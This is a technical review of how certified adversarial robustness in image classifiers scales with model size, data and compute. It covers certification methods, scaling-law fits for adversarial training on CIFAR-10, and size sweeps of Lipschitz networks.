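# How certified robustness scales with model size, training data and compute

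## Certified accuracy and what scaling means for it

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which someone can prove that no small change to the input would alter the label. The measure comes from research on image classifiers. A neural network may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after an adversary changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They can build networks for which such proofs are possible, but these networks label ordinary images less accurately than unconstrained ones, and the proofs cover only part of any test set. Elsewhere in machine learning, larger models, more data and more computation have improved results along smooth and fairly predictable curves. Researchers don't yet know whether certified accuracy improves in the same way, or whether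 more computation alone could raise it to the level of ordinary accuracy.

### Clean, certified and empirical robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. The other measures assume an adversary who can change each image by at most a radius ε, measured in some norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, taken over all the colour values in the image, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the radius. Computing it is NP-hard in general, as Prach and Lampert (2024) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, so exact methods become impractically slow as networks grow. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on it instead.

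Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried, is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because attacks can miss changes that would fool the classifier. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten "eight" on which a standard attack took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points without changing the network's answer. An exhaustive search over the same range of changes then found an image that the network read as a "two".

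Certificates approach it from below. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a proof that no change within the radius alters the label; many papers abbreviate it as CRA or VRA, for certified or verified robust accuracy. In the definition used in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), a certifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input. A sound certifier may still leave a robust input uncertified, because its method of proof is too coarse or runs out of time. Every certified image is thus truly robust, and every truly robust image survives every attack, which puts the measures in a fixed order:

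certified ≤ true robust ≤ empirical robust ≤ clean

How far apart these accuracies are depends heavily on training. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports clean, empirical robust and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. One network was trained adversarially, meaning that it learned to classify training images perturbed by an attack. It reached 78.71% clean and 35.93% empirical robust accuracy. Its certified accuracy was about zero, since the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The same architecture trained with MTL-IBP, which combines an attack-based loss with one built on provable bounds, reached 54.28% clean, 35.41% certified and 36.02% empirical robust accuracy. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy under attack, but the verifier could certify robustness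 only for the second, whose clean accuracy was about 24 points lower.

The second network's true robust accuracy lies in a range 0.61 points wide, so a perfect verifier could add at most that much to its certified accuracy, and any larger gain would require a different network.

These results depend on the certifier being sound, both in its mathematics and in its software. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a published certifier that passed 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than that figure allows. The paper also notes that a certificate guarantees only a stable label, so a confidently wrong network stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that are both certified and correctly classified.

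### Three ways to obtain a certificate

Bound propagation starts from the range of inputs the adversary can choose and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every value the network can produce. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps one lower and one upper limit for each unit. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. This proves that y never falls below zero. A classifier passes if the lower limit of the correct class's score stays above the upper limit of every other score. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice. However, interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on one another, which can make the bounds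 too loose. If two units both equal x, their difference is always zero, but for x between −1 and 1 interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2. This looseness builds up with depth. Gowal and colleagues found that training a network against the interval bounds changes the network so that the bounds become tight, and most later work in this family builds on that finding. Stronger verifiers also split the problem into cases, which requires compute that grows exponentially with network size.

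Randomized smoothing changes how a network is used without changing the network itself. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of an image, have the network label each copy, and take the most common label as the answer. The stronger the noise and the more lopsided the vote, the larger the ℓ2 radius within which that answer provably stays the same. The proof assumes nothing about the network's internals, so it applies to networks of any size. Certification does require many samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, the standard large image collection with 1,000 classes. Each certificate in their experiments also had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so for smoothing the first inequality above holds with high probability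 rather than with certainty.

Lipschitz networks have the guarantee built into their architecture. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz, so designers constrain each layer, often by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it. Computing the certificate then takes one run of the network and involves no randomness. Most ordinary networks also have a finite limit on their sensitivity, but it is usually estimated by multiplying the limits of all the layers, which gives a number so large that the resulting radius is too small to be much use.

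### One certificate worked through

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the correct class a score of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.6. The difference, 0.3, is the margin. A change of ℓ2 length ε to the image can move the whole vector of scores by at most ε. The adversary gains most by splitting that movement equally, pushing the top score down by ε/√2 and the runner-up up by ε/√2, because the squares of the two movements may add up to no more than ε². The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·ε, and the label cannot change as long as √2·ε is smaller than the margin:

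certified radius = margin / √2 = 0.3 / 1.414 ≈ 0.212

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the general version, whose denominator also includes the network's Lipschitz constant. The usual test radius for these networks is 36/255, or 0.141, which requires a margin of about 0.200 to certify. The example image passes. At 72/255, which papers also often report, the required margin is 0.399 and the same image fails.

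A large margin does not show that a network is robust unless the Lipschitz constant is also known. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin was 10.2 at the image and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. In the Lipschitz network, the margin declined slowly, at a bounded rate, and certified a radius of about 0.24.

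### Why results at different radii do not compare

Papers usually scale colour values to run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Three test settings are common in the literature, and they differ greatly in what they allow the adversary to do. The table expresses these settings in brightness steps for ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels.

| Setting | Most that one value can change | Change per value if all change equally | Greatest ℓ2 length |
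|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 36 steps | 0.65 steps | 0.141 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 1 | 255 steps | 0.66 steps | 1.00 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). An adversary who changes every value by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. But neither set of allowed changes contains the other, because the ℓ2 adversary can change a single value by 36/255, while the ℓ∞ adversary can change it by at most 8/255. A certificate in one norm can be converted to the other, but the resulting guarantee is much weaker. For example, a guarantee at ℓ2 radius 36/255 implies one at ℓ∞ radius 0.65/255, far short of 8/255.

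*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255, and Mao and colleagues report 35.41% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The difference is not evidence that Lipschitz networks are the better method, because the two results use different norms. Certified training with bound propagation works almost entirely in ℓ∞, and Lipschitz networks mostly in ℓ2. Gaussian smoothing naturally certifies ℓ2 balls, and its ℓ∞ radii are inherently small, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) acknowledges.

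ImageNet results allow a partial comparison between Lipschitz networks and smoothing. Hu and colleagues tested at 36/255, the usual radius for Lipschitz networks, and at 1, the usual radius for smoothing, training a separate model for each. With their largest architecture, they certified 41.2% of images at the smaller radius and 22.4% at the larger. The effect of a given radius also depends on image resolution. Radius 1 is seven times 36/255, but an ImageNet photograph has about 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. If the adversary spreads the change evenly, radius 1 on ImageNet therefore allows almost the same change per value as 36/255 on CIFAR-10. A trend in certified accuracy is meaningful only when the dataset, norm and radius are all held fixed.

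### Scaling laws and the quantities that scale

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or accuracy from the resources that went into it. Loss is the continuous error score that training tries to reduce. A common form, which researchers first used for language models, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training examples, and the remaining symbols are constants that researchers fit to results. The second term is the loss due to limited size: if α were 0.5, quadrupling the parameters would halve it. The third does the same for data. E is a floor that remains however large the model and the dataset become. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted laws of this kind to adversarially trained networks, whose robustness is empirical.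 Doing so takes a whole grid of training runs that vary size and data together, and ideally some further runs to check the predictions. A sweep over a few sizes on one dataset is weaker evidence. It can show that accuracy rises with size, but it can hardly separate a distant floor from a near one.

Certified accuracy adds another difficulty because it counts the images whose margin exceeds a threshold. In a 1-Lipschitz network tested at 36/255, raising the margins of a thousand images from 0.05 to 0.15 leaves the count unchanged, but raising them by another 0.06 adds all thousand. The loss may therefore fall smoothly while certified accuracy stays the same. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so a straight-line trend through a few measured points cannot continue indefinitely.

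Besides the number of parameters, researchers can vary the number of distinct training examples, the training compute and the compute used for certification. Images from a generative model can add distinct examples, unlike repeated passes over the same images. Training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), rises with model size and the number of examples processed. It also depends on the training method. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

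Certification compute has no counterpart in ordinary scaling laws. Using more of it can raise certified accuracy without changing the network, but only up to a limit. In smoothing, even if the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies of an image the same way, the certified radius is at most about 2.5 times the noise level, at the confidence Cohen and colleagues used. Using a hundred times as many copies raises that limit to about 3.8 times the noise level. Certification also takes so much compute that researchers test on fewer images. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images. With a sample that small, the sampling uncertainty for a certified accuracy near 50% is about two percentage points, which is as large as some of the improvements a scaling study would want to detect.

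### Two gaps

"Closing the gap" between certified and clean accuracy can mean two things. A model's own gap is its clean accuracy minus its certified accuracy. The gap to standard networks is the clean accuracy of the best unconstrained networks minus the certified accuracy of the best certified ones. Hu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy, so its own gap was 11 points. The best unconstrained networks reach about 100% on CIFAR-10, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, so the gap to standard networks is about 18 points.

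The gap between a model's clean and certified accuracy is a poor target on its own. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust at any radius and has no gap, but its clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both only 10%. Enlarging a model can also widen this gap while narrowing the one between its certified accuracy and the clean accuracy of standard networks. When Hu and colleagues enlarged a CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters without generated data, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 71.2% to 73.2%. The first gap therefore widened by 1.5 points, and the second narrowed by 2.

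The distinction matters even more at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 19 points below its own clean accuracy and about 65 points below the clean accuracy of the best unconstrained networks. Even if it could certify every image it labels correctly, it would still trail them by about 46 points.

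## Scaling laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10

At ℓ∞ radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 35.41%, while the best adversarially trained networks label about 74% of test images correctly under attack. Researchers also know much more about how accuracy under attack depends on scale than about how certified accuracy does. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 238 training runs at this radius. Their law is the most detailed trend available for comparison with certified training.

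### The grid of training runs

The team trained WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks that vary in depth and width, in eight sizes from 6 to 316 million parameters. The training images were generated at seven levels of quality. Five levels came from one diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step and produces much worse images in 5 steps than in 20. Two other generators supplied the remaining levels. The team measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. An FID of zero is a perfect match, and the seven sources ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. Training sets held between 5 and 100 million images, though only up to 30 million for three of the sources.

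With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image only once, so a longer run meant more distinct data. This let the team measure the benefit of a new image separately from that of a repeated one.

Training perturbed every image with a ten-step attack and minimised the TRADES loss, which is the ordinary error on the clean image plus a penalty for how far the attack moves the network's output. The law describes this loss on test images under a stronger, 40-step attack, so it reflects both clean and robust performance. Accuracy under the 40-step attack tends to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks.

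### The fitted law

The law has the same form as the one for language models, but image quality changes two of its constants:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

B′ = B·(1 + FID)^ζ

E′ = E·(1 + FID)^ε

As before, the first two terms stand for limited model size and limited data. The floor, E′, now depends on image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted A, B, E, α and β to 40 runs on the best images, then held those values fixed and fitted ε and ζ to runs on three other sources. This gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. The formula also matched the losses of networks trained on two sources left out of the fit. It fitted the worst source poorly, so the team built a more complex version to include it.

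Because ε is positive, worse images raise the loss floor, E′. They also shrink B′, because ζ is negative, so adding more of them helps less. A fitted straight line, accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, converts loss to accuracy and explains 98% of the variation. Combining this line with the formula for E′ gives the highest accuracy that each image quality allows.

| FID of the training images | B′ | Floor E′ | Accuracy at the floor |
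|---|---|---|---|
| 14.26 | 4.61 | 0.74 | 70% |
| 6.79 | 5.57 | 0.67 | 76% |
| 1.65 (best generator used) | 7.53 | 0.56 | 84% |
| 0 (hypothetical) | 9.89 | 0.48 | 90% |

The team's largest network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images with an FID of roughly 1.65. For this network, the law's size term is 0.059, its data term is 0.075 and its floor is 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which converts to an accuracy of about 74%. The network's measured accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. This run used five times as many images as any run in the main grid, so the close match is a meaningful but imperfect test of the law. AutoAttack is slightly harsher than the attack used to fit the law, the training set also included real photographs, and the generated part repeated some of its 300 million distinct images.

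About four fifths of the predicted loss is the floor. Enlarging the network or the dataset can only reduce the remaining fifth.

### Dividing compute between model and data

For these networks, training compute is close to

FLOPs ≈ 7822·N·D

For language models the usual multiplier is 6. The multiplier here is larger partly because an adversarial training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, equivalent to 27 forward passes instead of three. Constructing the perturbed image accounts for 21 of the 27. The rest of the difference comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the image. One forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter for each image, compared with two per parameter for each token in a language model.

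With compute fixed, a larger model means fewer images. The loss is lowest where a small shift of compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when α·A/N^α equals β·B′/D^β. Solving for N and D gives

N* ∝ FLOPs^0.48 and D* ∝ FLOPs^0.52

With a hundred times more compute, the model should be about nine times as large and the dataset about eleven times as large, which is close to the equal split that researchers had found for language models. This split holds only for high-quality images. For the lowest-quality images, a simpler method that traced the lowest loss at each level of compute gave exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for dataset size. More images of that quality add little, so most of the extra compute should go into the model.

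By this standard, the record holder of early 2023, a 267-million-parameter network by Wang and colleagues, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, which raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. A model half the optimal size can reach the same predicted loss if it is trained for longer, which takes only about 10% more compute.

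With compute divided this way, the part of the loss above the floor falls by about 24% for each tenfold increase in compute. The largest run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. With images of the same quality, the law predicts a gain of about 2.4 points from the next tenfold increase and 1.8 points from the one after. Reaching 80% would take several thousand times the compute of the largest run.

### The plateau near 90%

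The study's best-known prediction is that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, assuming images with an FID of zero. Even with an unlimited supply of such images, the study estimates that reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 700 million times the compute of its largest run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. With the best images the team had, the scaling law's ceiling is about 84%, so no amount of compute would reach human performance without a better image generator.

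The best network in the study was still 16 points below the plateau, so both the loss floor and the straight line from loss to accuracy are extrapolations. The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. The more complex version of the law has a loss floor of 0.52 for perfect images, which would put the plateau at about 87% if the same conversion to accuracy applies. The simpler method fits a power law with no floor, so it has no plateau. For one set of good images, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is below the main law's floor of 0.56 for those images. The three methods agree well on how to divide compute and on the losses within the measured range, but less well on the plateau.

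### Images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for an independent explanation of the floor. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people labelled the perturbed versions of these images, rating their confidence as low or high each time, and later labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 labelled the perturbed images as a fourth participant. The people were on average 25% less accurate on the perturbed images than on the clean ones, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. If people would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack, average human accuracy is 90.46%.

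The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most participants chose the same wrong class, because the attack had added features of another object. The others were too ambiguous to recognise. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

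This is good evidence that an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 images show, but weaker evidence for a limit at exactly 90%. All three people belonged to the research team. The attack targeted the network, so the human figure doesn't measure how people would do against perturbations designed to fool them. The number of invalid images may also depend on the network, since the paper cites earlier work in which attacks on more robust networks fooled people more often.

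Scores above 90% also remain mathematically possible despite the invalid images, because the benchmark still counts the original label as correct. A network could reach such a score by continuing to answer "horse" when people no longer see a horse, and a certificate at this radius would guarantee that behaviour. At the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 usually used for Lipschitz networks, the largest possible change is only about a twelfth as long, so the human result does not imply a similar ceiling there.

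### A smaller study with little new data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a bleaker conclusion a few months earlier. They trained 320 WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and gave some of the networks a million generated images. They then took the best network at each of 19 levels of compute and fitted a power law to its AutoAttack accuracy:

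accuracy = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

The constant depends on the unit used for compute, so the exponent is the informative part. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, a gain of 1.4 points at 60% accuracy. The fit explained 76% of the variation, and the best network reached 60.14%.

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that extra compute yields smaller gains in adversarial training than in standard training, but they based the comparison on growth rates reported elsewhere and did not train a matching set of standard networks. Their extra compute also went largely into bigger models, more attack steps and repeated passes over the same images. In the later law, a dataset of one million good images has a data term of 0.31, about four times its value at 500 million. The law does not cover repeated passes, but it suggests that extra compute helped so little here because the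 networks had too few distinct images. Debenedetti and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since accuracy rose faster with compute in the networks trained with generated data. Generated images have a different effect on certified models.

They also tried to reproduce a network that Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues published in 2021 with 63.58% AutoAttack accuracy, but got 59.92% with the same setup. This 3.7-point difference between implementations is larger than the gain the later law predicts from the next tenfold increase in compute, so small improvements between papers are poor evidence of a scaling trend.

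### Records since 2024

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that evaluates defences with AutoAttack, lists a 2018 network at 44.04% and the best network from 2020 at 65.87%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranks first at 73.71%, although other methods have produced higher scores.

The closest competitor on the leaderboard is *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training by inserting an operation that blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average. Adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised the AutoAttack score to 75.28%. A stronger attack, adapted to get past the operation, reduced the figure to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network.

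*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to each image and then repeatedly applies a filter that smooths it while keeping edges sharp. With adversarial training, this method reached 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack. Because random defences can make standard attacks look weaker than they are, Stalder and colleagues also tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise, and accuracy was 73.00%. They acknowledge that some of the filter's benefit at larger radii may come from hiding useful gradients from the attacker.

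The highest published score without such additions appears to be 74.97%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports it for a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and learns how they relate to one another. The network is not on the leaderboard.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Standard AutoAttack | Stronger or better-suited attack |
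|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | none lower |
| The same with *MeanSparse* | 366 million | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stalder and colleagues | 178 million | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| Wu and colleagues | 302 million | 95.76% | 74.97% | none reported |

Other gains have been small. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal, in addition to its images. This raised AutoAttack accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86% for a common mid-sized WideResNet.

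### Whether the predictions have held

Wu and colleagues' results provide the best check on Bartoldson and colleagues' law, because they scaled up a different architecture. Their smaller transformer, with 85 million parameters, reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs (of 50,000 images each) and 72.52% after three times as many. The larger transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. The last of these runs took about 18 times as much compute as the first and scored 3.7 points higher. For WideResNets, the law predicts a gain of 3.8 points over the same range of compute. The transformer therefore improved at about the expected rate, from a slightly better starting point. Its training used only 50 million distinct generated images, each several times.

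The smaller transformer also needed generated data. In a shorter experiment, Wu and colleagues trained it on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy under a 40-step attack was 56.85% with only real images, 73.56% with only generated images, and 73.77% with the best mixture, which was 90% generated.

The forecast of slow growth has held so far. The plateau remains untested because no published network has come within 15 points of it.

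Stalder and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to AutoAttack accuracy against the logarithm of compute, using results from earlier papers, including Bartoldson and colleagues' own. The line rises by 4.21 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The law with a floor gives nearly the same average, with gains of about 5, 4 and 3 points over the last three tenfold increases up to the largest run. Beyond that run, the forecast depends heavily on the formula. The straight line reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOPs, where the law gives about 80% with current images and 86% with perfect ones. The shrinking gains within the measured range favour the law, but existing results don't rule out a considerably higher ceiling. Extrapolations of certified accuracy have the same problem and rely on far fewer data points.

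Stalder and colleagues found that with their filter, the line starts higher but rises by only 3.25 points per tenfold increase, so the filter helps less as training grows. They suggest two explanations, saturation near the 90% limit and large networks learning to do what the filter does. They too had trouble reproducing results. Their version of a WideResNet that RobustBench lists at 67.31% reached only 64.40%.

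### Scaling beyond CIFAR-10

Studies of other models and attacks give mixed results on scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing image classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included geometric masks, corruptions and changes of artistic style, with no limit on the size of the change. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point fall in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point fall. Larger models tended to have more training data, and the classifiers also differed in architecture and training method, so these estimates are weaker than those from a controlled grid. Data quality also mattered, as it did in the CIFAR-10 law, since some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust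 than others trained on far larger collections.

In language models, adversarial training seems to need a smaller share of the original training compute as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the adversarial training compute needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% in spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. This compute grew with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. As a share of the original training compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. No model reached the target when trained against a weaker attack. These results cover only the compute needed to reach a fixed target against one attack, so they leave open whether robustness has a ceiling.

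Compute can also be used at inference. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this mostly on small vision-language models. Extra inference compute did not automatically help against attacks, even where it improved results on clean data. It helped substantially when training had prepared the model to apply security instructions to adversarial inputs.

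## Size sweeps in Lipschitz networks from 2021 to 2025

There is much less evidence on how size affects Lipschitz networks than on how it affects adversarial training, for which Bartoldson and colleagues ran a grid of 238 training runs. Between 2021 and 2025, most papers on Lipschitz networks introduced a new kind of layer and compared one or two networks with earlier designs. A few also varied the size of a single design. In those sweeps, certified accuracy typically rose by a few points before the gains shrank or stopped.

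### Why capacity is hard to add

In a Lipschitz network, every added layer also affects the certificate. The exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network is NP-hard to compute, hence the usual product bound:

Lip(network) ≤ Lip(layer 1) × Lip(layer 2) × … × Lip(last layer)

Overestimating this product by some factor divides the certified radius by the same factor. If each layer's constant is 5% too high, the product is 2.7 times too high after 20 layers. A margin of 0.3 would then give a certified radius of 0.080 instead of 0.212, so the input would not count as certified at 36/255 (about 0.141).

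The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be higher than the network's true constant even if each layer's constant is exact. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they stretch all directions equally. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson note in *LipNeXt* that the product bound can be tight when all the weights are orthogonal or nearly so.

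However, orthogonality restricts the functions each layer can represent, and enforcing it takes extra computation. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) analysed seven ways of constraining a convolution. For five of them, the computation needed to transform the weights grows with the cube of the number of channels (the parallel feature maps in a layer), compared with the square for an ordinary convolution.

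Residual connections make very deep ordinary networks trainable, but they also cause a problem in Lipschitz networks. A residual block adds its input x to the output of a small branch g, and the usual bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 + Lip(g). Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that this bound is rarely tight, because it is reached only when the two vectors being added point the same way. In high-dimensional space, they are more likely to be nearly perpendicular. If the branch turned every vector through a right angle without changing its length, each block would stretch its input by √2, but the bound would be 2. Over 12 blocks, the true factor would be 64 and the bound 4,096.

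Their solution was LiResNet, whose residual branch is a single convolution, with the nonlinear step placed after the addition. The sum x + Conv(x) is itself a convolution, so its Lipschitz constant can be estimated directly. They then compared three designs with 6, 12 and 18 blocks on CIFAR-10, using the same loss. Certified accuracies here and below are at ℓ2 radius 36/255 unless another radius is given. LiResNet rose from 65.5% to 66.3% and then 66.6% as blocks were added, while conventional residual networks stayed at about 60%. Plain convolutional networks fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12, and failed to converge with 18.

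Attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Hu, Zou and colleagues built transformer variants from substitutes with bounded Lipschitz constants. The best variant reached 63.3%, at least three points below a LiResNet of the same depth and width.

### Parameter counts across designs

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared their design, BRONet, with earlier networks on CIFAR-10, all trained without generated images. They retrained LiResNet and took the results for the other earlier networks from the literature. In the table, Cayley, SOC, LOT and BRONet use orthogonal layers, while CPL, AOL and SLL use layers that only guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

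| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT-20 | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| Cayley Large | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC-20 | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| BRONet-M | 37 million | 81.2% | 69.7% | 40.7% |
| BRONet-L | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LiResNet with extra dense layers | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
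| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| CPL XL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |

CPL has thirteen times as many parameters as LOT but almost the same certified accuracy. Across the nine networks, the logarithm of the parameter count explains less than 3% of the variation in certified accuracy at 36/255.

Some small networks also matched or beat much larger ones. A LiResNet with 5 million parameters reached 78.7% clean and 64.4% certified accuracy, about the same as CPL with 236 million. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a LiResNet of the same depth and width reached 29.0% certified accuracy, compared with 23.2% for an SLL network that had 1.1 billion parameters by Lai and colleagues' count.

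The ranking also depends on the radius. At 108/255, AOL and SLL come first, although their clean accuracy is the lowest in the table. Designers can set the loss to favour larger margins over clean accuracy, so some of the differences probably reflect that choice more than the quality of the network.

Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into nearly the same architecture, with the same loss and the same generated images, and certified accuracy ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The rest of the design and the training therefore seem to matter more than the layer type. Hu, Zou and colleagues had earlier found a much larger disadvantage for SLL layers in their architecture, 59.5% against 66.9%. But Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) later found, in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, that the public SLL code produced layers that were not 1-Lipschitz, so older SLL figures should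 be read with some caution.

### Depth and width in LiResNet

Comparisons within one design remove most of these complications. Hu, Zou and colleagues tested LiResNet at different sizes without generated images, varying the number of blocks at 256 channels and the number of channels at 12 blocks. Their standard CIFAR training lasted 800 epochs on one A100 GPU. CIFAR-100 has images like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

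| Blocks × channels | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 certified | Tiny-ImageNet certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 64 | not reported | 64.6% | 36.5% | 28.7% |
| 12 × 128 | not reported | 65.6% | 37.5% | 29.8% |
| 12 × 256 | 80.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 30.0–30.3% |
| 12 × 512 | 81.3% | 66.9% | 38.3% | 30.6% |
| 6 × 256 | 79.9% | 65.5% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| 18 × 256 | 81.0% | 66.6% | 38.0% | 30.6% |
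| 24 × 256 | 81.2% | 66.8% | 38.2% | 30.7% |
| 30 × 256 | 81.3% | 66.9% | 38.4% | 30.6% |
| 36 × 256 | 81.2% | 66.9% | 38.3% | 30.4% |

On CIFAR-10, going from 6 to 12 blocks added 0.8 points, and going from 12 to 24 added another 0.5. Gains stopped at 30 blocks on CIFAR-10 and at 24 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the deepest network did slightly worse. The exact stopping points are uncertain because these last differences are tiny and the paper gives two figures 0.3 points apart for the same 12 × 256 network on Tiny-ImageNet.

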